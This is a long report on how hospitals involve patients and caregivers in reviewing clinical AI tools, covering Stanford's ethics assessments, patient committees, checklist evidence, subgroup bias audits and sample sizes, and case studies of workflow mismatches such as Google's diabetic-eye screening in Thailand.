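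The developers wanted to reduce missed diagnoses among women and non-white patients. The reviewers found that most of the patients whose records the tool would screen were probably white. The tool might therefore mainly help white patients, and the hospital might have too few non-white patients to tell whether it helped or harmed them. The ethics reviewer wrote that the design team would need to calculate whether there would be enough.

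The first-stage report recommends going ahead with planning and notes that this question is still unanswered, but its only listed next step is to find staff with time to do the work. The second-stage report recommends a silent trial and doesn't mention the question. The monitoring template has a space for results by group, so the concern could come up again there, but neither of the first two reports assigns anyone to do the calculation.

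A project can easily move ahead without anyone fixing a problem that a reviewer honestly recorded on the checklist. A hospital can prevent this by requiring that every unsatisfactory answer become either a condition of approval or a task with a named owner and a due date.

The same assessment ranks a false alarm as the least harmful kind of error, which patients might have disputed. The values in its own simulation, which came from clinicians and earlier research, support this ranking less clearly. On a scale where perfect health is 1, taking unnecessary medicine lowers a healthy person's score by 0.05, to 0.95. Going without medicine lowers the score of a patient with moderate disease by the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.85. The ranking may still be right, because most false alarms would lead only to an extra test, but HEAL-AI now includes questions for patients about this sort of choice.

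According to the financial section, a significant part of the profit would also come from testing people who turn out not to have the disease, and insurers might object. The ethics section mentions extra costs and procedures but not this incentive. A patient might well have asked who makes money when the tool is wrong, but the reviewer interviewed only the people leading the design, as the report notes. The assessment was done before the panel existed.

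### The insurance appeals tool

HEAL-AI has since published three sample ethics reports, listed on its *Resources* page. They cover a tool that helps radiologists write reports, one that writes notes on clinic visits, and one that predicts whether the hospital could overturn an insurer's refusal to pay, then drafts the appeal. Hospitals have good reason to want the appeals tool because, as the Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI, Insurance Denials—and the Future of Health Policy* explains, many refusals are reversible, but health systems often lack the staff to appeal every one.

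In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) draw partly on Stanford's own reviews of tools like this. Through interviews, they found that some of the administrative staff who prepare insurance requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it fails. They therefore recommend training users so that they know where to look for errors.

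They also warn that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions may give low odds to any appeal of a kind the insurer has usually rejected, even if those rejections were wrong. Staff then stop filing these appeals, and the insurer benefits from its wrong decisions. The no-show predictor has the same fault when a patient's cancellation is lost and it counts the patient as a no-show.

For this problem, Mello and colleagues recommend looking beyond simple measures like speed and approval rates, and watching for models that learn "in perverse ways". This advice is sound but hard to act on. A more definite checklist item could require the hospital to appeal 50 refusals that the tool advised against appealing, and count how many appeals succeed. Without such a test, the hospital never learns which other appeals it should have made. The billing manager could report the result within a few months,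 and a patient whose treatment an insurer had refused could have suggested the test.

The brief doesn't separate what patients contributed from what staff or researchers contributed, so it can't show whether the panel noticed either problem.

### Has the review stopped anything?

Two of the first six tools that Callahan and colleagues assessed went ahead. The researchers explain three of the other four outcomes by cost. A tool that screens for heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year. A tool to keep cancer patients out of the emergency department required full-time nurses for a small group of patients. A sepsis tool would have needed outside money because the projected costs of its missed cases were high compared with the benefits of its correct alerts. The researchers give no reason for the fourth, which estimates calcium in the heart's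 arteries from scans.

Both tools that went ahead had raised ethical concerns. One was the artery disease tool. The other helps staff document and code hospital care for about 35,000 patients a year, and reviewers had warned that it could increase what patients pay. Callahan and colleagues write that projects tend to succeed when the hospital can monitor their ethical problems or fix them by changing the workflow.

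So in these six cases, no tool is known to have failed on ethical grounds. HEAL-AI says it sometimes helps the hospital say no, but its account of the process gives no example. Coaching may fix problems before the committee sees them, so the lack of refusals isn't necessarily a bad sign. To judge this, an outsider would need a list of the conditions the committee imposed and a record of whether they were met.

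### What patients are said to have changed

The editorial reports that after a year, patients were providing "valuable, actionable insights" without slowing the assessments. It adds that people with long experience of care in the hospital can point out problems in the workflows to which a new tool would be added. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, the May 2026 STAT article credits the patients with "reshaping tech decisions from alert fatigue to missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws".

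Patients could plausibly influence these subjects, since someone whom nurses have woken at four in the morning for a blood test knows something about it that a data scientist doesn't. But the institute's summary doesn't explain what the hospital had planned in each case, what a patient said, or what happened next. It briefly answers the last of the four questions about hidden problems, stating that designs or decisions changed. It doesn't establish whether the team would have noticed the problems anyway or whether patients were better off.

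The evidence also comes from people with a stake in the programme. The lab's two directors wrote the editorial with two patients from the panel. Stanford Impact Labs, one of the lab's funders, describes the lab in *Healthcare AI* as a partnership with the hospital whose tools it reviews. These ties don't make the account untrue, and the two patients are well placed to know whether anyone listened to them. But patients who felt ignored would be less likely to stay on a panel and help write about it.

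Timeliness would be the easiest claim to check. The lab could publish how long each assessment took, with and without a focus group.

### Committees with patients on them

In Britain, the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a consortium that develops and deploys health AI, includes patients on its Data Allocation Committee, alongside clinicians, data protection experts and scientists. The committee oversees proposals for AI projects. In a guest post for Understanding Patient Data, a website about the use of health records, two patient members, Stephen and Clive, describe four years of this work together with Robin, the centre's lead for AI ethics and governance. They have reviewed infrastructure plans, contracts and many development projects.

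Much of their advice is meant to let patients disagree with professionals. The patient members meet Robin privately to go through anything unclear and to speak frankly. If they prefer, Robin then raises their points at the executive meeting without naming anyone. Members of Stanford's panel talk to a moderator instead of the executives, so they don't face the difficulty of disagreeing in the same way, but they also can't reply to an executive who misunderstands them.

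Stephen judges the public involvement in a proposal by whether anything changed after the conversation. The three also suggest asking who has the final say and whether this matches how the project describes its collaboration with patients. It's a good test, but their post doesn't explain how their own committee votes or whether its patient members could block a proposal that everyone else supported.

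A committee like this can reject a bad idea before a developer has spent years on it, but it can't yet know how clerks will use the finished product. If the patient who emailed to cancel had reviewed a request for attendance data, she would have found little to object to unless someone had already told her how the clinic recorded missed appointments. A hospital therefore needs to involve patients again when it tests the tool locally, even if others have approved the use of the data.

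The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has a board of patients and community members that advises its leaders on health AI. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* reports that the board has developed its own framework for evaluating AI projects. This framework is closer to a patients' checklist than Stanford's seven principles are. Researchers, clinicians and administrators can present projects to the board, but if this is optional, those with the most doubtful projects have the least reason to do so.

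### Whether any law requires it

As of December 2026, no law or accreditation rule appears to specifically require hospitals to involve patients when they review AI tools. Mello and colleagues write that healthcare organisations in the United States largely exclude patients from AI governance.

Some rules and guidelines come close. English law gives NHS bodies a general duty to involve the people who use their services in planning and in some decisions about changes. A no-show predictor that changed how patients get appointments might fall under this duty, but the duty isn't specific to AI, and a hospital can sometimes meet it just by giving people information. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests, but doesn't require, that organisations involve representatives of affected groups when they assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights. The Joint Commission, which accredits many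 American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025.

Singapore's guidelines for health AI recommend involving everyone with a stake in a tool. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* points out that the guidelines don't specify who should represent patients or how. If a developer recruits whoever is easiest to find in patient advocacy groups, the panel may be made up of people who are good with technology and already well served by the health system. A legal requirement to "involve patients" could have the same weakness.

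Even without a law requiring it, a hospital can write into its purchasing rules that the committee won't consider an AI tool until someone has answered the patients' questions and attached the evidence.

### Does a required checklist become a formality?

The more a hospital insists on a checklist, the more reason its staff have to learn which answers get a tool approved, which could reduce the review to box-ticking.

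Aucouturier and Grinbaum defend a checklist they use to train people in AI ethics. Its questions are open-ended, and users select the ones most relevant to their case. Trainees can usually list five to ten problems in a one-hour session, but then discussing which of them are serious is harder. Their critics had suggested measuring and comparing people's ethical concerns. Aucouturier and Grinbaum reply that a score might help a group agree, but that the group should never treat it as final.

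They are probably right that a list can start a good discussion. But trainees have no tool to get approved and no contract waiting, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a project manager with both would act. The artery disease report also shows that careful discussion isn't enough, because the reviewer thought seriously about equity and still nobody was responsible for the calculation.

Surgery has much better evidence on what happens when hospitals adopt a checklist. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff used a 19-item list to confirm things like the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the timing of antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients studied before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% of the 3,955 studied afterward,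 and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use such checklists and made them report publicly on how often they did. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they rule out an effect as large as the first study's.

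One likely explanation is that the eight hospitals had local teams who trained staff and watched whether they followed the steps, while many in Ontario mainly had a form to complete. But the two studies can't prove this. Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement, and both studies compared hospitals only with their own earlier results. A Dutch study of about 25,000 patients by van Klei and colleagues (2012) found lower mortality among patients whose checklist staff had completed in full, but not among those whose checklist was only partly completed. This result could also be misleading, because staff may skip steps in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

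Still, a hospital that reports completing its AI checklist for every tool has shown about as much as Ontario's hospitals did. It would learn more by picking a few completed checklists each year and having someone else answer one question from scratch. For the no-show predictor, that means pulling another 40 missed appointments and searching the inbox for cancellations. If the second person finds lost cancellations and the first reported none, the committee should ask how the first person reached their answer before it approves anything else from that clinic.

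## Finding hidden bias: what participants notice and what only data shows

Once a patient has said where to look, a clerk can find lost cancellations in a clinic's inbox. But if the no-show predictor is wrong about 12% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, no patient can report the gap, because each knows at most their own score. Finding it requires a subgroup audit, a statistical comparison of a system's errors or effects across groups of patients.

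Which method works better depends on how the bias arises:

| Source of bias | What a patient or caregiver could notice | What a subgroup audit would add |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has the wrong goal, or predicts a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what matters) | That the target isn't what they care about, if someone tells them the target | Whether one group is sicker than another at the same score |
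| People are missing from the data | That people like them never reach the clinic | How the records compare with the local population, though nothing about people without records |
| Labels reflect past neglect | That their own record is wrong | How often this happens in each group, if there is an independent measure to check against |
| Error rates are unequal | Very little | The rates, if each group is large enough |
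| Access to the tool is unequal | That they or their neighbours can't use it | Where each group drops out |

An audit usually compares a tool's predictions with outcomes in the hospital's records, often the same kind of records the tool learned from. If those records contain the wrong target or unfair labels, a biased tool can pass the audit.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. At the time, such software was scoring about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

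The researchers had the software's inputs and scores, what it was trained to predict, and the health records of the people it scored. Outside researchers rarely get all of these. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

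The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The researchers then compared the same scores with patients' health and found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

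Both results can be true because less money was spent on equally ill Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as jobs and child care that leave no time for appointments, poor transport, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost reproduces the effects of any of these causes.

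To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no software knows in advance. Another experiment gives a better idea of what a new target could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict something different, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

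| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model also found more of the illness but fewer of the most expensive patients.

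The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This experiment used existing data, and the company and the researchers were still working towards a version for general use when the study came out. The study therefore doesn't show that any patient got better care.

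Doctors had done little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors could look at a patient's records before deciding, but they considered patients one at a time, so they would have had difficulty seeing a pattern across thousands.

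### Could a patient panel have questioned the target?

The panel would probably have noticed the bias if someone had told them what the software was predicting. Patients who hear that it "finds people who need extra help" have little to object to. If they hear that it "predicts how much your care will cost next year", a patient who keeps putting off appointments because she can't leave work may well reply that she costs very little and is quite ill. Patients know from their own lives about most of the causes that Obermeyer and colleagues list.

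However, specialists could have made the same objection. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, yet the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A patient could have connected this spending gap with the choice of cost as the target, but it was a team of researchers who did, and they don't describe any patient involvement.

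Without the health records, a panel also couldn't have proved its point, because the averages seemed to show the opposite. Black patients were sicker overall, so they had slightly higher scores than White patients (the 52nd percentile versus the 50th) and higher costs ($8,442 a year versus $7,540). The manufacturer could have answered a worried panel with these figures and its accurate cost predictions.

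A checklist can combine patients' and caregivers' experience with data analysis. One question would be "What exactly does the tool predict, and who could need help but get a low score?" The panel answers the second half from experience. An analyst then compares patients with equal scores to see whether the people the panel named are sicker than the rest.

### Knee pain that the X-ray grade missed

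Clinicians' measurements can also be a poor target. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Things outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or the grade may miss damage inside the knee, in which case they may need physical treatment that they aren't getting.

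Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this with data on 4,172 patients. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain each patient reported rather than the radiologist's standard grade, then ran it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point questionnaire. Differences in the standard grade accounted for 9% of this gap, and differences in the network's score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32% against 16%) and between those with and without a college degree (30% against 8%).

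The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the grade left out, although nobody knows what those signs are. More than half of the racial gap remains unexplained, so stress and other outside causes may also contribute.

In the same study, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large mixed groups. The networks trained on mixed groups explained on average 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, while the one trained without Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much.

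Patients with severe damage on X-ray are more likely to get a knee replacement. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. This estimate comes from a simulation, and the study didn't follow anyone through treatment.

The patients took part only as research subjects, but their reports exposed the problem. If one patient tells a workshop that her knee hurts more than the X-ray suggests, a doctor can attribute the pain to stress, and neither can prove the other wrong. With thousands of pain reports and X-rays, researchers could test both explanations. A checklist should therefore cover whether a tool's labels come from patients or staff and, if from staff, whether anyone has compared them with what patients say.

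### What recent participatory studies brought out

*Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Saha and colleagues, 2025) studied Spanish-speaking patients in the United States by interviewing 14 patient navigators, who interpret for patients, go with them to appointments or help them use technology. Each hour-long interview used six storyboards about AI, including one in which a translation tool gets an idiom wrong. The researchers started with navigators partly because they worried about taking information from vulnerable patients and giving little back. But the navigators were speaking on patients' behalf, and they used AI tools extensively at work, unlike many of the people they help.

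The most useful observation for an auditor came from two navigators, who said that patients from Guatemala often give Spanish as their preferred language because Spanish interpreters are easier to get, even if they speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al. A hospital that compares its English and Spanish speakers would count these patients as Spanish speakers. If a tool fails them, their results are averaged with the rest of the Spanish group's, and an analyst who has only the language field can't separate them.

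Another navigator said families who share a bed with their baby usually tell the doctor they use a crib, because they know it's the expected answer. A model trained on those records would learn from false answers.

Navigators also described people a tool might never reach. One had made a flyer with a QR code that played health information in Q'anjob'al, then found that many families didn't know how to use the code. Another said most of his adult clients still had flip phones or landlines. Some families avoid giving personal details because they fear immigration officials will find them, though one navigator thought the families he helps rarely think about privacy.

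The largest of the recent projects took place in Catalonia. Piera-Jiménez, Vilarasau Creus and colleagues (2026), in *Cocreating Principles for Digital Health Equity*, brought together 68 patients, 38 caregivers, 83 health professionals, 50 managers and 26 experts before the region planned its new health information systems. The first round left out technology so that people wouldn't limit their descriptions of care to existing tools. It identified 13 barriers, including language, poor digital skills, long waiting lists and computer systems that can't exchange records. A second round turned these into ten principles.

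One self-employed electrician was offered physiotherapy in eight months but couldn't afford to wait. Someone in that position may pay for private treatment or go without. Either way, a model trained on the public system's records could treat the missing physiotherapy as a lack of need, much as the American software treated low spending as a sign of good health.

The Catalan project concerned digital systems in general, not AI tools. Piera-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that migrants and underserved communities were under-represented, although digital systems often serve these people worst. Only two of the 97 patients and caregivers who gave their age were under 36. Principles such as "health for everyone, everywhere" are too broad to check, so a hospital would find the 13 barriers and the stories behind them more useful.

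A third paper, *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity* (Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues, CHI 2025), explains why participants might not raise bias at all. It reviews earlier research and reports no new sessions. Of the 25 papers in its core set, 14 focused on health equity and covered designing health AI with people outside the research team. The most basic of the eight gaps it identifies is that projects rarely focused on racial equity or helped participants think about the causes of racial inequity, such as discrimination and poor housing. It cites workshops on creative AI tools where participants didn't consider questions of justice until the organisers prompted them.

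A panel may say nothing about bias because nobody asked. But people who are asked about racism will usually find something to say about it, whether or not it affects the tool, so the note-taker should record which concerns participants raised before they were prompted. The review relies on the judgement of experienced researchers and on searches of a single computing library, so it may have missed projects in medical journals.

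None of the three papers measured a bias in an AI tool. They provide leads, and an auditor could follow up several of them:

| Concern | What an auditor could measure |
|---|---|
| Speakers of Mayan languages give Spanish as their language | Ask a sample of "Spanish-speaking" patients what they speak at home, then compare the tool's errors |
| Families withhold phone numbers and addresses | The share of records without a working number, by language |
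| People can't use QR codes or apps | The share of invited patients who complete each step, by age and language |
| People who can't wait pay privately or go without | What happened to a sample of those who left the waiting list |

### What discussion cannot do

Suppose a tool's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom it detects, is 90% in one group but only 80% in another. The tool misses sick people twice as often in the second group.

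A panel of 14, with seven people from each group, would often fail to show this difference, even if all 14 had the disease and knew whether the tool caught it. On average, the tool would miss 1.4 people in the worse-served group and 0.7 in the other. The worse-served group would report more misses only about 55% of the time. The groups would tie 27% of the time, and the better-served group would report more misses 17% of the time. A real panel would do worse, because most members won't have had the disease, and people rarely learn that software missed them.

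For an audit, statisticians usually ask for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. They also accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of people with the disease required in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. The gap is squared, so smaller gaps require many more people. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% takes about 680 people with the disease in each group.

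Healthy patients don't count towards these totals because sensitivity is measured only in people who have the disease. If 10% of patients have it, the audit needs about 1,960 patients from each group. If a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, the audit needs about 39,200 patient records to include that many from the group.

A much larger comparison group helps a little, because its rate is then known almost exactly. The smaller group still needs at least 125 people with the disease, or about 1,250 patients in total.

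Many real datasets fall short of this. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes one on kidney injury with 20,413 patients, of whom 14,774 were White, 1,584 Black, 731 Hispanic and 508 Asian. Suppose 10% of each group had some disease, and a tool caught 90% of cases among White patients but 80% in one of the other groups. An audit would have an 86% chance of detecting the gap if it affected Black patients, 56% if it affected Hispanic patients, and 42% if it affected Asian patients. This dataset is also far larger than the minimum of 511 patients that a standard calculation gives for developing a model from this data. A random sample of 511 would include about 13 Asian patients.

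### When an audit finds nothing

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of audit methods by Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, lists three reasons an audit might find no disparity: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. The printed result looks the same in all three cases. Their experiments used only synthetic data, so they show how audits can fail but not how often hospital audits do.

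Small group size becomes a bigger problem when an auditor combines characteristics, for example to study older women who need an interpreter. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for adequate statistical power, but only 31.3% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) adds that a group of only a few people may never provide conclusive evidence, however badly a tool appears to treat them. For such groups, what patients and caregivers say may be the best evidence available.

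Many developers don't publish even the simple comparisons. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methods guide, says researchers should be expected to check performance by sex, ethnic group and other key characteristics, especially when samples are large enough. But *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity.

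Bissoto and colleagues also looked for groups that nobody had thought to name. They used a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays to train a model to recognise enlarged hearts, and tested it on about a tenth of them. The model detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women, but 60% in Black patients and 43% in White patients. A panel worried about racial bias might not have guessed that the model would miss a smaller share of enlarged hearts among Black patients. The model also gave Black patients more false alarms.

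An algorithm then sorted the test images into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and features of the images. Sensitivity in these groups ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60% in the groups the researchers had defined from patients' records. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about one in ten enlarged hearts.

Part of this spread comes from the method. The algorithm used the model's own predictions, so it could group together images that the model nearly always called enlarged. That group had the 98% sensitivity, but the model also wrongly called almost every normal heart in it enlarged. AUC, the measure of ranking used for the no-show scores, is less affected by this kind of grouping, and it differed significantly in only that one group. The gaps in other groups, which no patient could have reported, are still worth investigating.

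Bissoto and colleagues couldn't fully explain several of the groups, even though the collection records more than 80 factors. Pacemakers characterised one of the worst-performing groups, but the team could see this only because other researchers had marked pacemakers on 200 of the test images. A patient or a nurse might suggest other features to mark.

### Using each method to direct the other

Participants should give their input before the audit because an audit can't test everything. If an analyst compares 20 groups that the tool treats equally, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison looks significant at the 5% level, assuming independent tests. A panel of patients and caregivers can reduce the number of comparisons by choosing the groups it has reason to worry about. It can also say which records it distrusts and what outcome it would count as harm.

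Analysts may not realise how much they depend on this kind of information. Roy and colleagues tested a method for working out whether stand-ins for disadvantage in the data were causing a disparity. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when the researchers gave it the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases where the model was at fault and gave no warning. A caregiver who knows that "no phone number" often means "afraid of immigration officials" can help an analyst choose better columns.

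Before running the audit, the analyst should write down the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect in each group. Finding no difference for Hispanic patients is weak evidence that no gap exists if the audit had a 56% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points.

The results should then go back to the panel, including any gaps that nobody predicted. For example, the no-show predictor might be least accurate for patients from one town who have early appointments. The analyst may not know why, but a caregiver on the panel might know that the first bus arrives at nine. The clinic can test whether the bus schedule explains the gap by offering some of these patients later appointments.

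If a group is too small to audit, the hospital can pool its data with other hospitals, review every known error in that group by hand, or have a person check the tool's output for those patients. It shouldn't tell the panel that its concern was unfounded. But if an audit had enough patients, used an outcome that the panel accepted, and found no gap large enough to matter, the panel should be willing to replace its question on the checklist with another.

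## Finding workflow mismatches

Even if an audit shows that a tool predicts equally well for every group, patients benefit only when somebody acts on its predictions. Heart failure clinics, for example, may ask patients to weigh themselves at home every morning, since a sudden gain can mean fluid is building up. Suppose software checks the weights of 500 patients and correctly flags 2% of them each day, producing 70 alerts a week with no false alarms. If the clinic's nurse can make eight calls each weekday, the backlog grows by 30 a week. After four weeks, 120 patients are waiting, and a newly flagged patient will wait three weeks for a call.

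Price and Von Raesfeld (2026), in *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, call this "early awareness without early care". Price edits a journal of participatory medicine and Von Raesfeld is a patient. They argue that people who have received an alert take on the extra work of monitoring their symptoms more closely, searching for information and trying to interpret it alone while they wait. Caregivers probably share much of this work. The editorial has no measurements of its own, but a clinic can easily check its own numbers for a gap between alerts and available care.

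A second nurse would shorten the queue but wouldn't fix other mismatches. A tool may suggest a different drug after the doctor has already sent the prescription. A hospital may send patients home earlier because a device will monitor them, which leaves a daughter to charge the device and answer its alarms. A clinic's camera, phones or internet connection may be worse than the ones the developers used.

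### Drawing the path from output to action

A team can look for these problems by writing down every step the tool depends on, from the person who supplies the data to something that changes for the patient. It then questions whoever performs each step. For the heart failure tool, the path might look like this:

| Step | Who does it | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the patient | Patient or caregiver | What happens on a morning when standing is too hard? |
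| Send the weight from a phone | Patient or caregiver | Where in your home do you get a signal? |
| Open the alert | Nurse | What are you usually doing when it arrives? |
| Call the patient | Nurse | How many calls can you make in a day, and who makes them when you're away? |
| Answer and describe symptoms | Patient or caregiver | Do you pick up when you don't know the number? |
| Change the dose | Doctor | Can you do this without seeing the patient? |
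| Collect the medicine | Caregiver | Who stays with the patient while you're out? |
| Take the new dose and stop the old one | Patient or caregiver | How do you know which tablets to stop? |

Patients and caregivers carry out five of the eight steps, and a hospital's flowchart may well leave those five out. The team can rarely watch these steps, but it can ask a few caregivers to record every alarm, call and errand in a diary for a week.

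It helps to ask about the last time something happened. A manager may repeat the policy that every alert gets a call the same day, while the nurse can describe what happened last Tuesday. The team should also ask what people would stop doing to make time for the new step. If the nurse would stop calling newly discharged patients, the tool's accuracy figures won't reflect that loss.

Small failures compound over a series of steps. If each of the eight steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight work only 43% of the time. A model that detects 95% of the patients who are getting worse would then lead to treatment for 41% of them. Improving detection to 99% would raise the share treated to 43%, while making one of the steps completely reliable would raise it to 45%. Real failures aren't independent, since someone with no phone signal will fail at several steps, but the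 team can use this calculation to decide whether to spend its money on the model or on the clinic.

The path also gives reviewers questions for the ethics checklist, such as how many alerts the tool will produce in a week, how many the named person can handle, and what happens to the rest.

### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. To catch the damage early, nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures in batches to an eye specialist, who usually replied within one to two weeks. Google had a deep-learning system that could assess a photograph on the spot. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when 11 clinics used it. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, watched the nurses at work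 and interviewed them.

Google had trained the model on high-quality images and, as a sensible precaution, set it to reject poor ones. But the nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. The system also needed to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

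In response, the researchers changed one step so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone sent the patient elsewhere (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The nurses also saw benefits in the tool, and several hoped its results would convince doctors who dismissed the nurses' readings.

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that the nurses and patients could have prevented these oversights if Google had involved them before deployment. This is plausible for the slow internet, which every nurse in those clinics knew about. It is less clear for the rejected images, because the nurses knew about the bad light and the developers knew about the quality threshold, so a workshop would have found the problem only if someone had connected the two. It would have been simpler to test the software, before installing it,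 on photographs the clinics were already emailing to specialists. A sample of 200 would have produced about 40 rejections.

The model itself was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme up to March 2020. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. But a commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), notes that nobody had yet validated solutions for the slow connections or the problems with cameras and their operators. These mismatches were still obstacles to wider use two years after Beede and colleagues described them.

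### An antidepressant tool that clinicians questioned early

In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (2021), Jacobs, He and colleagues looked for mismatches while their tool was still a prototype. The tool was meant to help primary care clinicians choose an antidepressant, which usually takes trial and error. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, AI recommendations did not make clinicians' choices more accurate.

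Ten clinicians looked at the first version in 30-minute video sessions. It displayed the patient's chance of staying on the same drug for at least three months (a "stability score"), the chance of dropping out of treatment early, charts of what had influenced each prediction, and a list of suitable drugs. The clinicians found several problems:

- *Some didn't know what to do with the scores.* One wondered what she or he would do differently if the dropout score were higher or lower.
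- *The stability score could do harm.* A clinician might see a "stable" patient less often, and that patient might be at home suffering from side effects.
- *The charts took too long to read.* American primary care appointments last about 20 minutes on average. Clinicians wanted to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on trials and colleagues' experience, instead of judging every prediction.
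- *The records didn't include patients' preferences.* Someone may care more about avoiding one side effect than another, and the model had no data on this.

Jacobs and colleagues then changed the design. The new version suggested next steps, such as an earlier follow-up visit, for patients with a high risk of dropping out. Clinicians could add a patient's symptoms and see the recommended drugs change. The new version also replaced the charts with a link to information on how the researchers had validated the model.

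Eight clinicians, four of them new, tried this version and got confused when the tool gave a surprising result, such as a high dropout risk for an apparently healthy middle-aged woman. They often gave up on the recommendation. They wanted an explanation, even though the first round had led the researchers to remove the charts. The two findings are compatible, since the clinicians wanted explanations only for surprising results, and wanted to know about causes they could act on. The researchers would have missed this if they had stopped after the first round.

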